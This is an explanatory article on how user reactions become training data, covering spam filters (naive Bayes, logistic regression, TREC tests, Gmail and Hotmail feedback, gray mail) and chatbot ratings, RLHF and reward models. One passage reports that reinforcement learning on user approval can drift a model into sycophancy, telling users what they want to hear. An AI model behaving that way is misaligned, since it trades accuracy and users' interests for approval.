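# User feedback as training data: from spam filters to chatbot ratings

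## How a user's reaction becomes training data

User feedback is anything a person does in response to a system's output that the system's operator records and can use. Examples include pressing "Report spam" in an email program and pressing the thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. Operators use this feedback to change their software after release. Personal spam filters were already learning from it in the late 1990s. Chatbots in 2026 also learn from it, but it now takes many more steps to get from a user's click to a change in the software.

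### What the two systems do

A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each item to one of a fixed set of categories, in this case spam and ham (mail that is not spam). Many filters first compute a score. In the teaching example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, the score is the estimated probability that a message is spam, and the developer picks a threshold above which messages go to the spam folder. If two messages score 0.99 and 0.51, a threshold of 0.5 sends both to the folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first.

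Developers count a filter's two kinds of mistake separately. The false positive rate is the share of ham that the filter marks as spam, and the false negative rate is the share of spam that it lets through. Suppose a filter receives 600 ham and 400 spam messages, marks 6 of the ham messages as spam, and lets through 40 of the spam messages. Its false positive rate is 1% and its false negative rate is 10%. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it sorts correctly, is 95.4%, which doesn't show the difference between the two rates. Raising the threshold generally hides less ham but lets in more spam. Missing a job offer usually harms the reader more than seeing an advertisement in the inbox, which is why Google warns against simply setting the threshold at 0.5.

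A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". The software chooses among plausible continuations partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This is why chatbots have a button for regeneration, which lets a user ask for another answer to the same prompt.

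Both systems consist largely of numbers called weights. A simple filter may have one weight for each word in its vocabulary, while a large language model has billions. Training means running the program on examples and adjusting the weights a little each time to bring the output closer to the desired output. For a filter, the desired output is a label, the category attached to an example, such as "spam". A language model does most of its early training without labels, because the desired output is the next word in the text. Developers use human judgement later to turn a program that continues text into one that answers people well.

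Ground truth is the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. Despite the name, it can be wrong, because a label from a user records what that person did, and they may have misread the message or hit the wrong button. Errors in labels are called label noise, whether they are random or systematic.

People often describe such arrangements as having a "human in the loop". Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the phrase a loosely defined idiom and gives it two meanings: a policy of viewing AI output sceptically, and a system in which people help shape, evaluate and refine a model's behaviour. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies it to any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention. Either source's definition would cover an engineer who checks AI-written code, but the humans discussed here are ordinary users of a released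 product.

Users differ from annotators, whom companies pay to label examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators saw the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more replies. They then answered set questions, ranked replies against each other or rewrote bad ones. One regular question was whether the reply was a false refusal, meaning that the model had declined something it should have answered. A user who sees a thumb icon has no such guidelines and doesn't have to press anything. But the user knows why they asked the chatbot their question, while an annotator has to guess.

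### From a click to a changed system

A spam report and a thumbs-down become training data through the same steps. The system produces an output, the user reacts, and the operator records the reaction and converts it into a label or a score. The operator then trains the system on this data and releases the updated version.

Suppose Gmail delivers a newsletter to the inbox, in effect classifying it as legitimate, and the reader presses "Report spam". The message moves to the Spam folder. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, Google also receives a copy, which it may analyse, and later mail from the same sender may go to Spam as well. To turn that copy into a training example, the operator only has to label it "spam", the category named on the button. A training program can then adjust the filter's weights using this message and many others, and the operator runs the adjusted filter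 on new mail. Google tells users only that Gmail gets better at identifying similar messages as they report more spam.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a bread recipe, gets one with far too much salt, and presses the thumbs-down. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the entire conversation attached to the feedback may be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does not train on chats from its commercial products by default, but its *Is my data used for model training?* makes an exception for users who report feedback through the thumbs buttons. The operator therefore has the request and the recipe, but not the reason for the click unless the user types a comment.

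Both clicks are explicit feedback, which users give in order to judge the output. With implicit feedback, the operator infers the user's judgement from behaviour, such as regenerating, editing, rephrasing or leaving. The GPT-5 version of ChatGPT, released in 2025, had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists users' switches between models among the signals used to train the router. Meta recorded whether a person continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Such signals are plentiful because nobody has to press a rating button. But the operator has to interpret them, and a person who leaves after one answer may have found what they needed or given up.

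A user's reaction is harder to convert into training data for a chatbot than for a spam filter, because a thumbs-down provides neither a category nor a better answer. How the operator can use it depends on the training method.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example conversations with good answers, which the model learns to imitate. A thumbs-up can help identify these answers, but a thumbs-down can only exclude a reply, unless somebody writes a better one or the user has already edited it into a good answer.

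In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The score is called a reward signal, and in practice developers combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company's signals are meant to capture, and says that the relative weighting of the signals shapes the model's behaviour.

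No company could ask people to rate every answer a model writes during this training. Developers therefore use human judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and they use its predictions in place of human ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the basic method, in which developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model to get high ratings from the reward model. This method, RLHF for short, became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert now describes it as one part of a longer process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

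Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, but a lone thumbs-down rates only one, so Meta handled user reactions separately. For most kinds of reaction, Nie and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user would react that way, coding each reply 1 if the user had and 0 otherwise. In the thumbs-up data, the zeros therefore include both people who disliked the reply and people who never thought about the button. Meta treated these predictions as auxiliary and relied mainly on annotators' preferences, reasoning that user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering.

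A single reaction may also never reach the model. Meta's characters drew too much traffic for the company to train on all of it. Staff filtered the logs for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicate prompts, and capped each character at 3% of the conversations in the sample. Users got a new version only after annotation, reward modelling, fine-tuning and several rounds of testing. *Feedback + Control*, Google PAIR's guide for people who build AI products, advises telling users about such delays. An update may have to wait for more data or the next release, and the improvement may be so subtle that the person who asked for it doesn't notice.

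Once the new version is released, the steps repeat, but the system's outputs have changed and people can react only to the new ones. Google defines a feedback loop as a situation in which a model's predictions influence the training data of the same model or another one. In a spam filter, the loop tends to produce one-sided feedback, which arrives only for outputs the user sees. Readers notice spam in the inbox and report it, but legitimate mail in the Spam folder often goes unread, so nobody corrects the filter and the next version trains on feedback that omits those mistakes.

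### Four uses of the same record

An operator can use the same stored reaction to train the shared model, adapt the system to a single user, help decide whether a new version is better than the old one, and show staff where the system fails. A wrong click causes different problems in each of these uses.

Random mistakes in user feedback partly cancel out when the shared model is trained. If three readers in a thousand report a bank statement as spam by accident, the other 997 outweigh them, provided the operator counts unreported mail as legitimate. Systematic errors do not cancel out, and with more of the same data the model learns them more thoroughly. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it favours whatever scores well, including answers that score well by mistake. If users tend to approve of agreement, a model trained on their approval can drift into sycophancy, telling everyone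 who uses it what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

Adapting the system to one user changes what counts as an error. If one subscriber reads a shop's weekly offers and another considers them spam, personal filters can satisfy both. Each filter has fewer examples to learn from, so one mistake by the user has more effect, but the harm stays within one account and the user can often repair it. Gmail has a "Not spam" button for this, and Google PAIR recommends that products let people revise earlier feedback or reset the system. Some adaptation involves no learning. A "show less of this" button, for example, may hide items without changing the model.

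Operators commonly run an A/B test to decide whether a new version is better. Some users get the existing version, others get the new one, and the operator compares the results. Before a general release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Such a comparison can tolerate a good deal of random error. Suppose 60% of users approve of the old version's answers and 65% approve of the new one's, but one click in ten records the opposite of what the user meant. The operator sees 58% and 62%. The gap has shrunk from five points to four, but the better version still leads, and a larger test can restore the lost precision. A larger test does not correct an error that favours one version. If people press thumbs-up for a friendly tone whatever the content, the friendlier version can win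 with worse answers.

Users' labels need to be more accurate for scoring a filter than for training one, because errors in the labels directly change the score. If the filter is wrong on 1% of messages and the labels are wrong on 3%, independently of each other, the two disagree on about 4%. About three quarters of the filter's apparent mistakes are then errors in the users' labels.

Staff can tolerate the most noise in user reports when they read them to find faults. A mistaken report takes a few minutes of their time, and one good report can expose a problem that no test covered. At Meta, feedback from the live product helped determine which questions annotators answered next. However, staff can't reliably estimate how common a fault is from the reports, because the people who report are not a random sample of users.

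### What a click measures

All four uses depend on what the user meant by the click, which the software does not store. A reader may report a message because it is a fraud, or report a newsletter they signed up for and no longer want, although Google suggests unsubscribing in that case. A user may give a thumbs-down because a statement is false, because it is true but unwelcome, or because they are irritated after a long afternoon. Google PAIR note that someone who interacts with content may be trying to dismiss it or giving in to a passing curiosity. A spammer with a few hundred email accounts can also press "Not spam" on their own advertisements, and the database does not distinguish those clicks from any others.

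## 1998 to 2009: spam filters trained by one person

Many early learning filters used one person's labels to sort only that person's mail, so spammers could not add labels of their own. These filters replaced much of the rule-writing that people had previously done.

### Why hand-written rules lost ground

By 1998 many commercial products let users write their own rules for filtering junk mail. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues objected in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998) that this took more skill than many users had, and that users had to keep revising the rules as junk mail changed. Rules also usually give a yes or no with no measure of confidence, so a user cannot require more certainty before the filter removes a message from the inbox.

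Keyword rules could block legitimate mail, because words such as "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" also occur there, as MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) explained. Spammers also soon evaded the rules by writing "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe". SpamAssassin, a popular open-source filter, ran about 800 tests on each message, added up their scores and marked the message as spam if the total passed a threshold, normally 5. But spammers routinely tested their messages on their own copies of SpamAssassin before sending them.

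Even an expert's rule could block legitimate mail. *Email Spam Filtering* (Cormack, 2008) describes a spammer who forged Cormack's address, which brought in a flood of bounced messages. Cormack wrote a rule to block any message that quoted the address without the name beside it. The rule stopped the bounced messages, but it also blocked an embassy's reply about a visa application, because the embassy had removed the name when it quoted the original inquiry.

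The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing rules to filter spam before he tried statistics. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly caught 1.2% of the legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules wrongly caught more legitimate mail. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) reports that counting words worked better immediately and turned up clues no rule-writer would have thought of. One of the best was "ff0000", the web code for bright red.

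### How a filter scores a message from word counts

Sahami and Graham both relied on a method called naive Bayes, which starts from how often each word occurs in the two kinds of mail. Write S for spam, H for ham, and w₁ and w₂ for two words in a message. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the message is spam:

P(S | w₁, w₂) = P(w₁, w₂ | S) × P(S) / P(w₁, w₂)

Dividing this by the matching expression for ham cancels the denominator and leaves the odds of spam against ham. One quantity is still hard to estimate: P(w₁, w₂ | S), the chance that a spam message contains this particular combination of words. With hundreds of words in a message, almost every combination is new. The "naive" step is to assume that words occur independently of each other within spam and within ham. The chance of the combination is then the product of the chances of the separate words, and the odds become:

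P(S | w₁, w₂) / P(H | w₁, w₂) = [P(S) / P(H)] × [P(w₁ | S) / P(w₁ | H)] × [P(w₂ | S) / P(w₂ | H)]

The first factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds before considering the words. The filter estimates each of the other factors by counting labelled messages.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a user's labels affect a message's score. Suppose a user has labelled 200 spam and 200 ham messages. "Refinance" occurs in 40 of the spam messages and 1 of the ham messages, so it multiplies the odds of spam by 40. "Meeting" occurs in 2 spam and 30 ham messages, so it divides the odds by 15. If the prior odds are even, a message with both words has spam odds of 40/15, or about 2.67 to 1, a probability of about 73%. A filter with a threshold of 50% would send it to the spam folder.

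The user finds the message there and marks it as legitimate. The filter now has 201 ham messages, of which 2 contain "refinance" and 31 contain "meeting". The factor for "refinance" drops from 40 to 20.1 because its ham count doubled from 1, while the factor for "meeting" hardly changes because its count was already 30. With the prior odds still even, the same message now scores 57%, which is above the threshold, so an identical message would go to spam again. It would take a second correction to lower the score to 46%.

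Small counts also cause problems. If "refinance" had never occurred in ham, its factor would be infinite, and any message containing it would be classified as spam regardless of the other words. Some filters avoid this by adding a small number, typically 1, to both counts. Graham instead kept every word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

The independence assumption is false. Cormack gives the example of "sildenafil" and "Viagra", two names for the same drug that tend to appear together. Naive Bayes counts them as separate pieces of evidence, which makes its probabilities too extreme. It can still sort messages well, because a message's score only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

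Sahami and colleagues accepted that their probabilities were inaccurate and classed a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%. Taken literally, that threshold implies that hiding one legitimate message is as harmful as letting through 999 pieces of junk. Their filter used words, phrases such as "be over 21", and other clues, including whether a message had attachments or came from a university address. They trained it on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then tested it on the 222 that arrived in the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was junk that somebody had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam", and the other two were news stories of little interest to the user. A week of one person's mail is too little to establish an error rate, but the result suggested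 that the approach was practical.

Graham trained the filter on about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages, and departed from strict naive Bayes in several ways. The program doubled the word counts from legitimate mail to avoid blocking it, gave unfamiliar words a spam probability of 0.4, slightly on the legitimate side, and used only the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from 0.5. It missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. Those results came from Graham's own mail, and Graham had tuned several of the settings by trial and error.

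The essay also proposed giving each user a separate set of word probabilities. Graham, who often wrote about the programming language Lisp, had never received a spam message containing its name, so a message that included the word was very likely to pass his filter. A spammer could not discover such words by testing messages on a public filter. Each user could also apply their own definition of spam. To collect labels, an email program would have two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, and would learn from both.

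In an interview with Haskins, Graham said he had not invented Bayesian spam filtering and took credit only for a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. That ease helped the method spread. Several open-source filters copied it, Mozilla built junk-mail classification into its email program, and SpamAssassin added a learning component to its rules. "Bayesian" became a loose name for almost any spam filter that learned.

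### Testing filters on the same mail

By 2004, published claims about spam filter performance were impossible to compare. One academic filter from 1998 had caught 92% of spam while hiding 1.16% of legitimate mail, whereas the developer of the DSPAM filter reported a peak accuracy of 99.991%. *Spam Filter Improvement Through Measurement* (Lynam, 2009) shows that such figures came from different mail, different test procedures and different measures. Overall accuracy was especially unhelpful because, if 95% of incoming mail is spam, a filter that marks everything as spam is 95% accurate.

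Lynam and Cormack developed a common test for spam filters, which became the basis of the Spam Track. The track ran from 2005 to 2007 at TREC, a yearly research conference hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The test software gives a filter one message at a time, in order of arrival. The filter returns a category and a score, and the software records them and supplies the correct label before sending the next message. The filter therefore never learns from later messages before classifying an earlier one, as it can when experimenters shuffle messages before dividing them into training and test sets.

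The recorded scores let the organisers work out afterwards what both error rates would have been at any threshold. Plotting these pairs of rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers can use two filters' curves to compare how much spam each misses when both hide the same share of ham. Otherwise, a filter could appear better at catching spam only because its developer had chosen a lower threshold.

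Researchers also needed mail that they could share. The organisers took about 43,000 messages that US regulators had published while investigating the energy company Enron, then added about 50,000 spam messages collected in 2005. They altered the spam to look as if Enron's server had received it in 2001 and 2002. They also ran the competing filters on private mail, which its owners did not have to publish, and the results broadly agreed with those from the public mail. Twelve groups took part in the first year, and the organisers tested 53 filters. The main test simulated a user who labelled every message correctly and immediately.

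An earlier study by the same researchers compared rules and learning on 49,086 messages that one person had received over eight months. Lynam ran SpamAssassin with its parts switched on and off. The fixed rules alone missed 9.49% of spam, and the learning component alone missed 2.10%. Together, with the user's labels, they missed 1.51% and hid only 6 of 9,038 legitimate messages. The rules still helped, but as a supplement to learning. They also became less effective over the eight months, with a fitted trend line rising from 7.7% of spam missed to 11.4%. The learning filters showed no such decline.

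The same study measured how much the user's labels helped. In SpamAssassin's standard configuration, the learning component trained itself on the output of the rules, without the user's labels. This version missed 7.49% of spam over the whole period, but its fitted miss rate fell from 16% to 2.7% by the end, compared with 1.4% for the version with labels. Much of the advantage of human labels came early.

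### Training on every message or only on mistakes

Users don't label all their mail, so developers had to decide how to treat the unlabeled messages. With Graham's two delete buttons, an ordinary deletion labels the message as ham. This produces many labels without extra effort from the user, but whenever a user deletes spam with the ordinary button, the filter is trained on a wrong label.

DSPAM trained on every message as soon as it classified it, and reversed that training if the user reported a mistake. The reversal is easy in naive Bayes because the program only has to subtract the message from one set of counts and add it to the other. Mistakes the user never reports stay in the counts as false labels.

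The alternative is to train only on errors. The perceptron, a learning method from the 1950s, works this way. It keeps a weight for each feature, such as a word, and classifies a message as spam if the weights of its features add up to more than zero. After a mistake it raises or lowers all those weights by a fixed step, and after a correct answer it changes nothing. This requires much less from the user, who only has to report mistakes. But the filter learns nothing from a message it classified correctly, even if the total was close to zero.

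A variant also trains on near misses, which are correct answers within a set distance of the threshold. Sculley (2007) compared the two versions in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, using two of the TREC collections with every label available. Adding near misses reduced the chance that a random spam message would score lower than a random ham message from 0.071% to 0.021% on the first collection (92,189 messages) and from 0.189% to 0.037% on the second (37,822 messages). Correctly sorted messages are therefore useful for training, although users have little reason to report them.

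Logistic regression uses every labelled message but learns most from the surprising ones. Like the perceptron, it adds up the weights of the features in a message. It then converts the total, z, into a probability of spam:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When a label arrives, the filter changes the weight of every feature present in the message:

new weight = old weight + δ × (y − p)

Here y is 1 for spam and 0 for ham, and δ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Cormack credits this version to Joshua Goodman and Wen-tau Yih. The standard form of logistic regression goes through all the training data repeatedly, but their filter takes one step for each new message and can then discard the message.

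The earlier invented message shows how this method differs from counting. The logarithms of the naive Bayes factors give starting weights of 3.69 for "refinance" and −2.71 for "meeting". They add up to 0.98, which again gives a spam probability of 73%. The user marks the message as ham, so y − p is −0.73. With a learning rate of 0.5, both weights fall by 0.36 and the probability drops to 56%. Logistic regression changes both weights equally, whereas naive Bayes reached almost the same probability by changing little except its factor for "refinance". If the filter had already scored the message at 1%, each weight would have fallen by only 0.005.

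This also reduces the double counting of related words. Once "Viagra" is enough to identify a message as spam, y − p is close to zero and "sildenafil" gains almost no weight from appearing beside it. But a wrong label is harder to remove, because the filter has no separate counts to subtract. Cormack knew of no efficient remedy except training on the message again with the correct label.

### Filters that ask for labels

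The size of the logistic regression step also shows which labels are worth requesting. If a message scores 99.99% and the user confirms that it is spam, the weights hardly change, but if it scores 50%, either answer changes them substantially. Some filters therefore put doubtful messages in an "unsure" folder for the user to sort. Choosing examples to label in this way is called active learning, and choosing those closest to the threshold is called uncertainty sampling.

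Earlier researchers had mostly selected messages to label from a large stored pool, which meant scoring the whole pool repeatedly. Sculley had the filter decide whether to request a label for each message as it arrived. One rule requested a label whenever the score lay within a fixed distance of the threshold. In theory, a filter using this rule could start out confidently wrong and never request the labels that would correct it. Another rule requested labels at random, which gave confident mistakes some chance of being corrected. The probability of a request was b / (b + d), where d is the distance from the threshold and b is a setting. If b is 0.1, the filter always requests a label at distance 0 but only one time in ten at distance 0.9.

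In the tests, filters trained on selectively requested labels matched the accuracy of those trained on randomly chosen ones, with as few as a tenth as many labels. The fixed-distance rule did well despite its weakness, because the filters tended to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones. Requests also became rarer as the filters improved. When Sculley set the rules to request about 3,000 labels over the larger collection, two of the rules were requesting labels for fewer than 1% of messages by the end. An email program might then need only one or two labels a day from each user. The experiment supplied every requested label immediately from the collection's answer key, so it did not measure how often people would ignore requests or answer them wrongly.

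### How much accuracy the labels added

*Autonomous Personal Filtering Improves Global Spam Filter Performance* (Cormack and Mojdeh, 2009) compared a personal filter of this kind with three widely used filters that received no user feedback. The personal filter used logistic regression with a learning rate of 0.004. Its features were overlapping four-character strings from the first 3,500 bytes of a message, so a single label could adjust thousands of weights.

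The first test used 123,100 messages from a public filtering contest held in 2008. It compared the personal filter, which could request labels for at most 1,000 messages (about 0.8%), with a commercial add-on for desktop email programs. When both filters hid 0.63% of the legitimate mail, the commercial filter missed 6.64% of the spam (about 6,600 messages) and the personal filter missed 0.04% (about 40).

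Cormack and Mojdeh's second test used the 266,424 messages that one real user received from July 2008 to March 2009. The personal filter delivered messages that appeared legitimate to the inbox and put uncertain ones in a separate folder, which the user checked from time to time. The user labelled 3,843 messages there, or 1.4% of the total. A major webmail service also filtered copies of the same mail. At equal false positive rates, the webmail filter missed 0.81% of the spam and the personal filter missed 0.04%.

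They then tested whether a personal filter could work without the user by training several filters on the existing filter's decisions instead of the user's labels. One used Dynamic Markov Compression, a data-compression method, to compare how well a model of spam and a model of ham predict the message. The table shows the percentage of spam each filter missed at the false positive rate given at the top of the column.

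| Filter | Contest mail, desktop filter (0.63% of ham hidden) | One user's mail, webmail filter (4.24% of ham hidden) | One user's mail, SpamAssassin (0.25% of ham hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing filter, no user feedback | 6.64 | 0.81 | 16.70 |
| Personal filter with requested labels | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Naive Bayes trained on existing filter | 0.29 | 0.14 | 18.86 |
| Naive Bayes combined with existing filter | 0.25 | 0.11 | 9.13 |
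| Compression trained on existing filter | 3.07 | 0.07 | 23.20 |
| Compression combined with existing filter | 0.63 | 0.05 | 12.59 |
| Logistic regression trained on existing filter | 5.98 | 1.03 | 31.36 |

The personal filter with requested labels came first in all three comparisons, well ahead of the existing filters. But the software simulated the contest labels from the contest's answer key, so they lacked a real reader's mistakes and omissions. The other two comparisons used real labels, but from only one recipient, whose earlier mail had also supplied the 49,086 messages in Lynam's study. The experiment did not use the webmail service's own feedback feature, so the result does not show how well that service would have done with the same labels.

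Cormack and Mojdeh also set the thresholds afterwards, to match the false positive rate of each existing filter. This makes the comparison fair, but a user has to choose a threshold before seeing the results. The webmail filter hid nearly 300 of the 6,908 legitimate messages, more than most people would tolerate. When the personal filter was held to SpamAssassin's much lower false positive rate on the same mail, it missed 0.65% of the spam instead of 0.04%.

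The work was also heavier than one or two labels a day, because the uncertain folder collected 3,843 messages, or about 14 a day. The person received nearly 1,000 messages a day, almost all of them spam, and Cormack and Mojdeh considered the work a modest burden compared with the spam avoided.

The filters trained without the user show that personal labels were not the only source of the improvement. On the contest mail, naive Bayes learned from the desktop filter's decisions and reduced the miss rate from 6.64% to 0.29%. It could outperform the desktop filter because the two used different evidence. The desktop filter looked for near-copies of known spam and missed messages that nobody had yet reported, but its mistakes had little to do with the words in a message. Naive Bayes counted words, so those mistakes were like random noise to it, and the far more numerous correct decisions outweighed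 them. Logistic regression did worse because it was better at finding patterns, including those in the desktop filter's mistakes, and so it reproduced many of those mistakes.

SpamAssassin's output made poorer training data. Many of its rules examined the content of messages, so a second filter that also examined content could learn its errors. Every filter trained on its output alone did worse than SpamAssassin. Combining SpamAssassin's score with that of naive Bayes reduced the miss rate to 9.13%, still 14 times the rate of the filter trained on the user's labels.

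Even the successful self-trained filter depended indirectly on human feedback, because its labels came from a desktop filter that compared each message with a database of spam that other people had reported.

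## 2004 to today: the report-spam button in webmail

When Google launched Gmail in 2004, Microsoft's Hotmail and Yahoo Mail already had millions of users. A large webmail service runs one filter for all its users, so one person's report can change where other people's mail goes. If a new scam reaches a million inboxes, the first few hundred people to report it can protect the rest, and people who never label anything still get a trained filter. But one user's mistakes and unusual tastes now affect other users' mail too, and the operator has to choose a single treatment for mail that users disagree about.

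### How reports entered Gmail's filter

*The War Against Spam* (2007), by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, described how Gmail filtered spam. The filter combined hand-written rules, rules learned from examples, a method for grouping similar messages, and a reputation score for each sender. User reports fed both the reputation scores and the learned rules.

A reputation score is useful only if Gmail knows who sent the message, but anyone can put a false address in the "From" line. Google therefore adopted two ways to check the sender. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can verify. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail used SPF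 and a forerunner of DKIM to identify the sending domain, then classified whole domains as spammy or not.

Gmail counted the spam and legitimate messages from each source, using both its own automatic decisions and users' clicks on "Report spam" and "Not spam". It used these counts to score each source, and sent mail from sources with very low scores straight to spam. Suppose a shop sends 10,000 messages and the filter marks 300 of them as spam. Readers then report 400 of the delivered messages as spam and mark 50 of the filtered ones as "Not spam". If each click overrides the filter's decision, 650 of the shop's messages, or 6.5%, count as spam. Readers labeled 450 of the messages, and the filter alone labeled the other 9,550.

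Taylor and colleagues called this a simple form of semi-supervised learning, which combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. It lets a score change quickly, which matters because the content and source of a determined attack can change by the hour. It can also reinforce a mistake. If a faulty rule sends a sender's mail to spam, the sender's reputation falls, and more of its mail is filtered unless enough readers mark it as not spam.

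The learned rules came from an in-house program that combined elements of decision trees and logistic regression and ran on many computers at once. Engineers supplied the possible clues, and the program calculated how much each one should count. It needed labelled examples, which were hard to get because many people rarely or never used the report button, including some who downloaded their Gmail to another email program.

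Google also had to decide how to label Gmail messages that users didn't report. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 1,000 inboxes and 300 people report it. If Google counts the other 700 copies as legitimate, most of the training examples teach the filter to deliver it. The lack of feedback was a worse problem for legitimate mail wrongly sent to the spam folder, because few users corrected those mistakes. Google used rules of thumb to sample messages for training, but Taylor and colleagues didn't disclose them. Sorting the spam folder by score could have helped users find mistakes, but Taylor and colleagues explained that Google had not done this because spammers could have sent test messages to their own accounts and learned how suspicious each one looked.

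### Asking volunteers about a random sample

Microsoft's patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes a way to collect labels without waiting for users to complain. The software picks messages at random from volunteers' incoming mail before the filter acts on them. It copies each message, marks the copy as a poll, and puts it in the volunteer's inbox with a request to vote "good" or "junk". The filter handles the original as usual. If the filter classifies it as spam, the original goes to the junk folder, but the copy still appears in the inbox.

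The poll therefore avoids the bias of one-sided feedback. Suppose volunteers receive 1,000 legitimate messages and the filter wrongly hides 20. A random poll of one message in ten will include, on average, 2 of the hidden messages and 98 of the delivered ones. Report buttons might produce no labels for the hidden messages. The poll also covers correctly sorted mail, so the operator doesn't have to guess whether an unreported message was sorted correctly.

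*Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (Yih, McCann and Kołcz, 2007) drew on a Hotmail system that polled volunteers to label mail, more than 100,000 of them a day in 2006 and more than 200,000 by 2007. Each volunteer got at most one request a day, so someone who received 500 messages a day had no more influence than someone who received five. The limit also reduced the damage a spammer could do by volunteering. The sample still left out a good deal of mail from known spammers, which Hotmail deleted before polling, and the volunteers may not have had typical tastes.

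The patent also describes "honeypots", email addresses that the operator publishes where people are unlikely to find them, so that anything sent there is almost certainly spam. Honeypots can produce far more examples than the polls, so Microsoft proposed giving their mail less weight in training to keep it from outweighing the volunteers' votes.

### Gray mail

Even a careful poll doesn't produce one correct label for every message. Yih and colleagues used the term gray mail for messages that some reasonable users want and others consider spam, such as newsletters and offers from shops. They cited an estimate that two thirds of email users were happy to receive unsolicited ads from companies they had already bought from, while one third considered them spam. People also tire of newsletters they once wanted, and some companies keep sending mail after people unsubscribe.

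Yih and colleagues trained a gray-mail detector on groups of almost identical messages that recipients had labelled differently. This worked better than treating messages with filter scores near 50% as gray mail, which performed poorly on 418 messages they had sorted by hand. Messages with uncertain scores may instead be spam that nearly got past the filter. When they used the detector to send gray mail to one filter and everything else to another, the number of missed spam messages fell by only about 2% to 6%, and both filters still ignored who the recipient was.

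Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured how common gray mail was in 2,672,222 polled Hotmail messages from April and May 2007. About 32% of the messages belonged to campaigns, defined as groups of at least five near-copies. For a quarter of this campaign mail, between 20% and 80% of the recipients who voted called it spam. Gray mail therefore made up at least 8.1% of the sample. Counting every campaign with any disagreement would raise the share to 21.2%, but some of those disagreements were probably voting mistakes.

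A shared filter can at best follow the majority on each campaign, which leaves the minority with the wrong result. In each gray campaign the minority was at least a fifth of the voters, so even the best shared filter would misplace at least 1.6% of all the mail. Chang and colleagues gave a slightly lower figure, 1.54%, but the two error counts behind it add up to exactly the number of campaigns in their sample, which suggests that they counted campaigns instead of messages.

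They also tried treating the disagreement as label noise. They trained a filter on campaign mail, then changed each label to match the majority vote for that campaign. Changing the training labels barely improved the filter. It looked much better when the test labels were changed, but only because the new labels ignored what the minority wanted. An operator who changes its test labels this way could report a large improvement that no user would notice.

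### A personal threshold for each user

Hotmail could not store a full personal filter for each of its hundreds of millions of accounts. Chang and colleagues looked for something much smaller and settled on one number per user, the estimated share of that person's mail that is spam. The formula is

P(spam | u) = (spam(u) + β × P(spam)) / (all(u) + β)

Here spam(u) is the number of user u's messages that are spam, all(u) is the total number the user received, and P(spam) is the share of spam in everyone's mail. The setting β, fixed at 1, controls how strongly the overall share affects the estimate. For a user with no history, the estimate equals the overall share, but the user's own mail soon outweighs it.

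A shared filter scores the content of the message. The system then combines the two estimates as odds:

odds of spam = content odds × user odds / overall odds

Dividing by the overall odds avoids counting the general level of spam twice. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the overall odds are 1. Based on its content, a shop's newsletter has 2 to 1 odds of being spam, a probability of 67%. Ana has labelled 80 of her last 100 messages as spam, and Ben 20 of his, so the formula gives them spam shares of about 80% and 20%. The newsletter then scores 89% for Ana and 34% for Ben. If the threshold is 80%, it goes to Ana's spam folder and Ben's inbox. In effect, each user has a personal threshold for the shared filter.

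To test this, Chang and colleagues needed mail that was likely to be gray. They could not identify gray campaigns as messages arrived, because users voted later, so they used mail from network addresses that had previously sent both spam and legitimate messages. The test covered 1,875,321 messages to 197,183 users. When the filter hid 10% of the legitimate messages, it caught 38.2% of the spam using content alone and 60.8% when it also used the user's number. A 10% false positive rate would be unacceptable for ordinary mail, but this subset was deliberately difficult.

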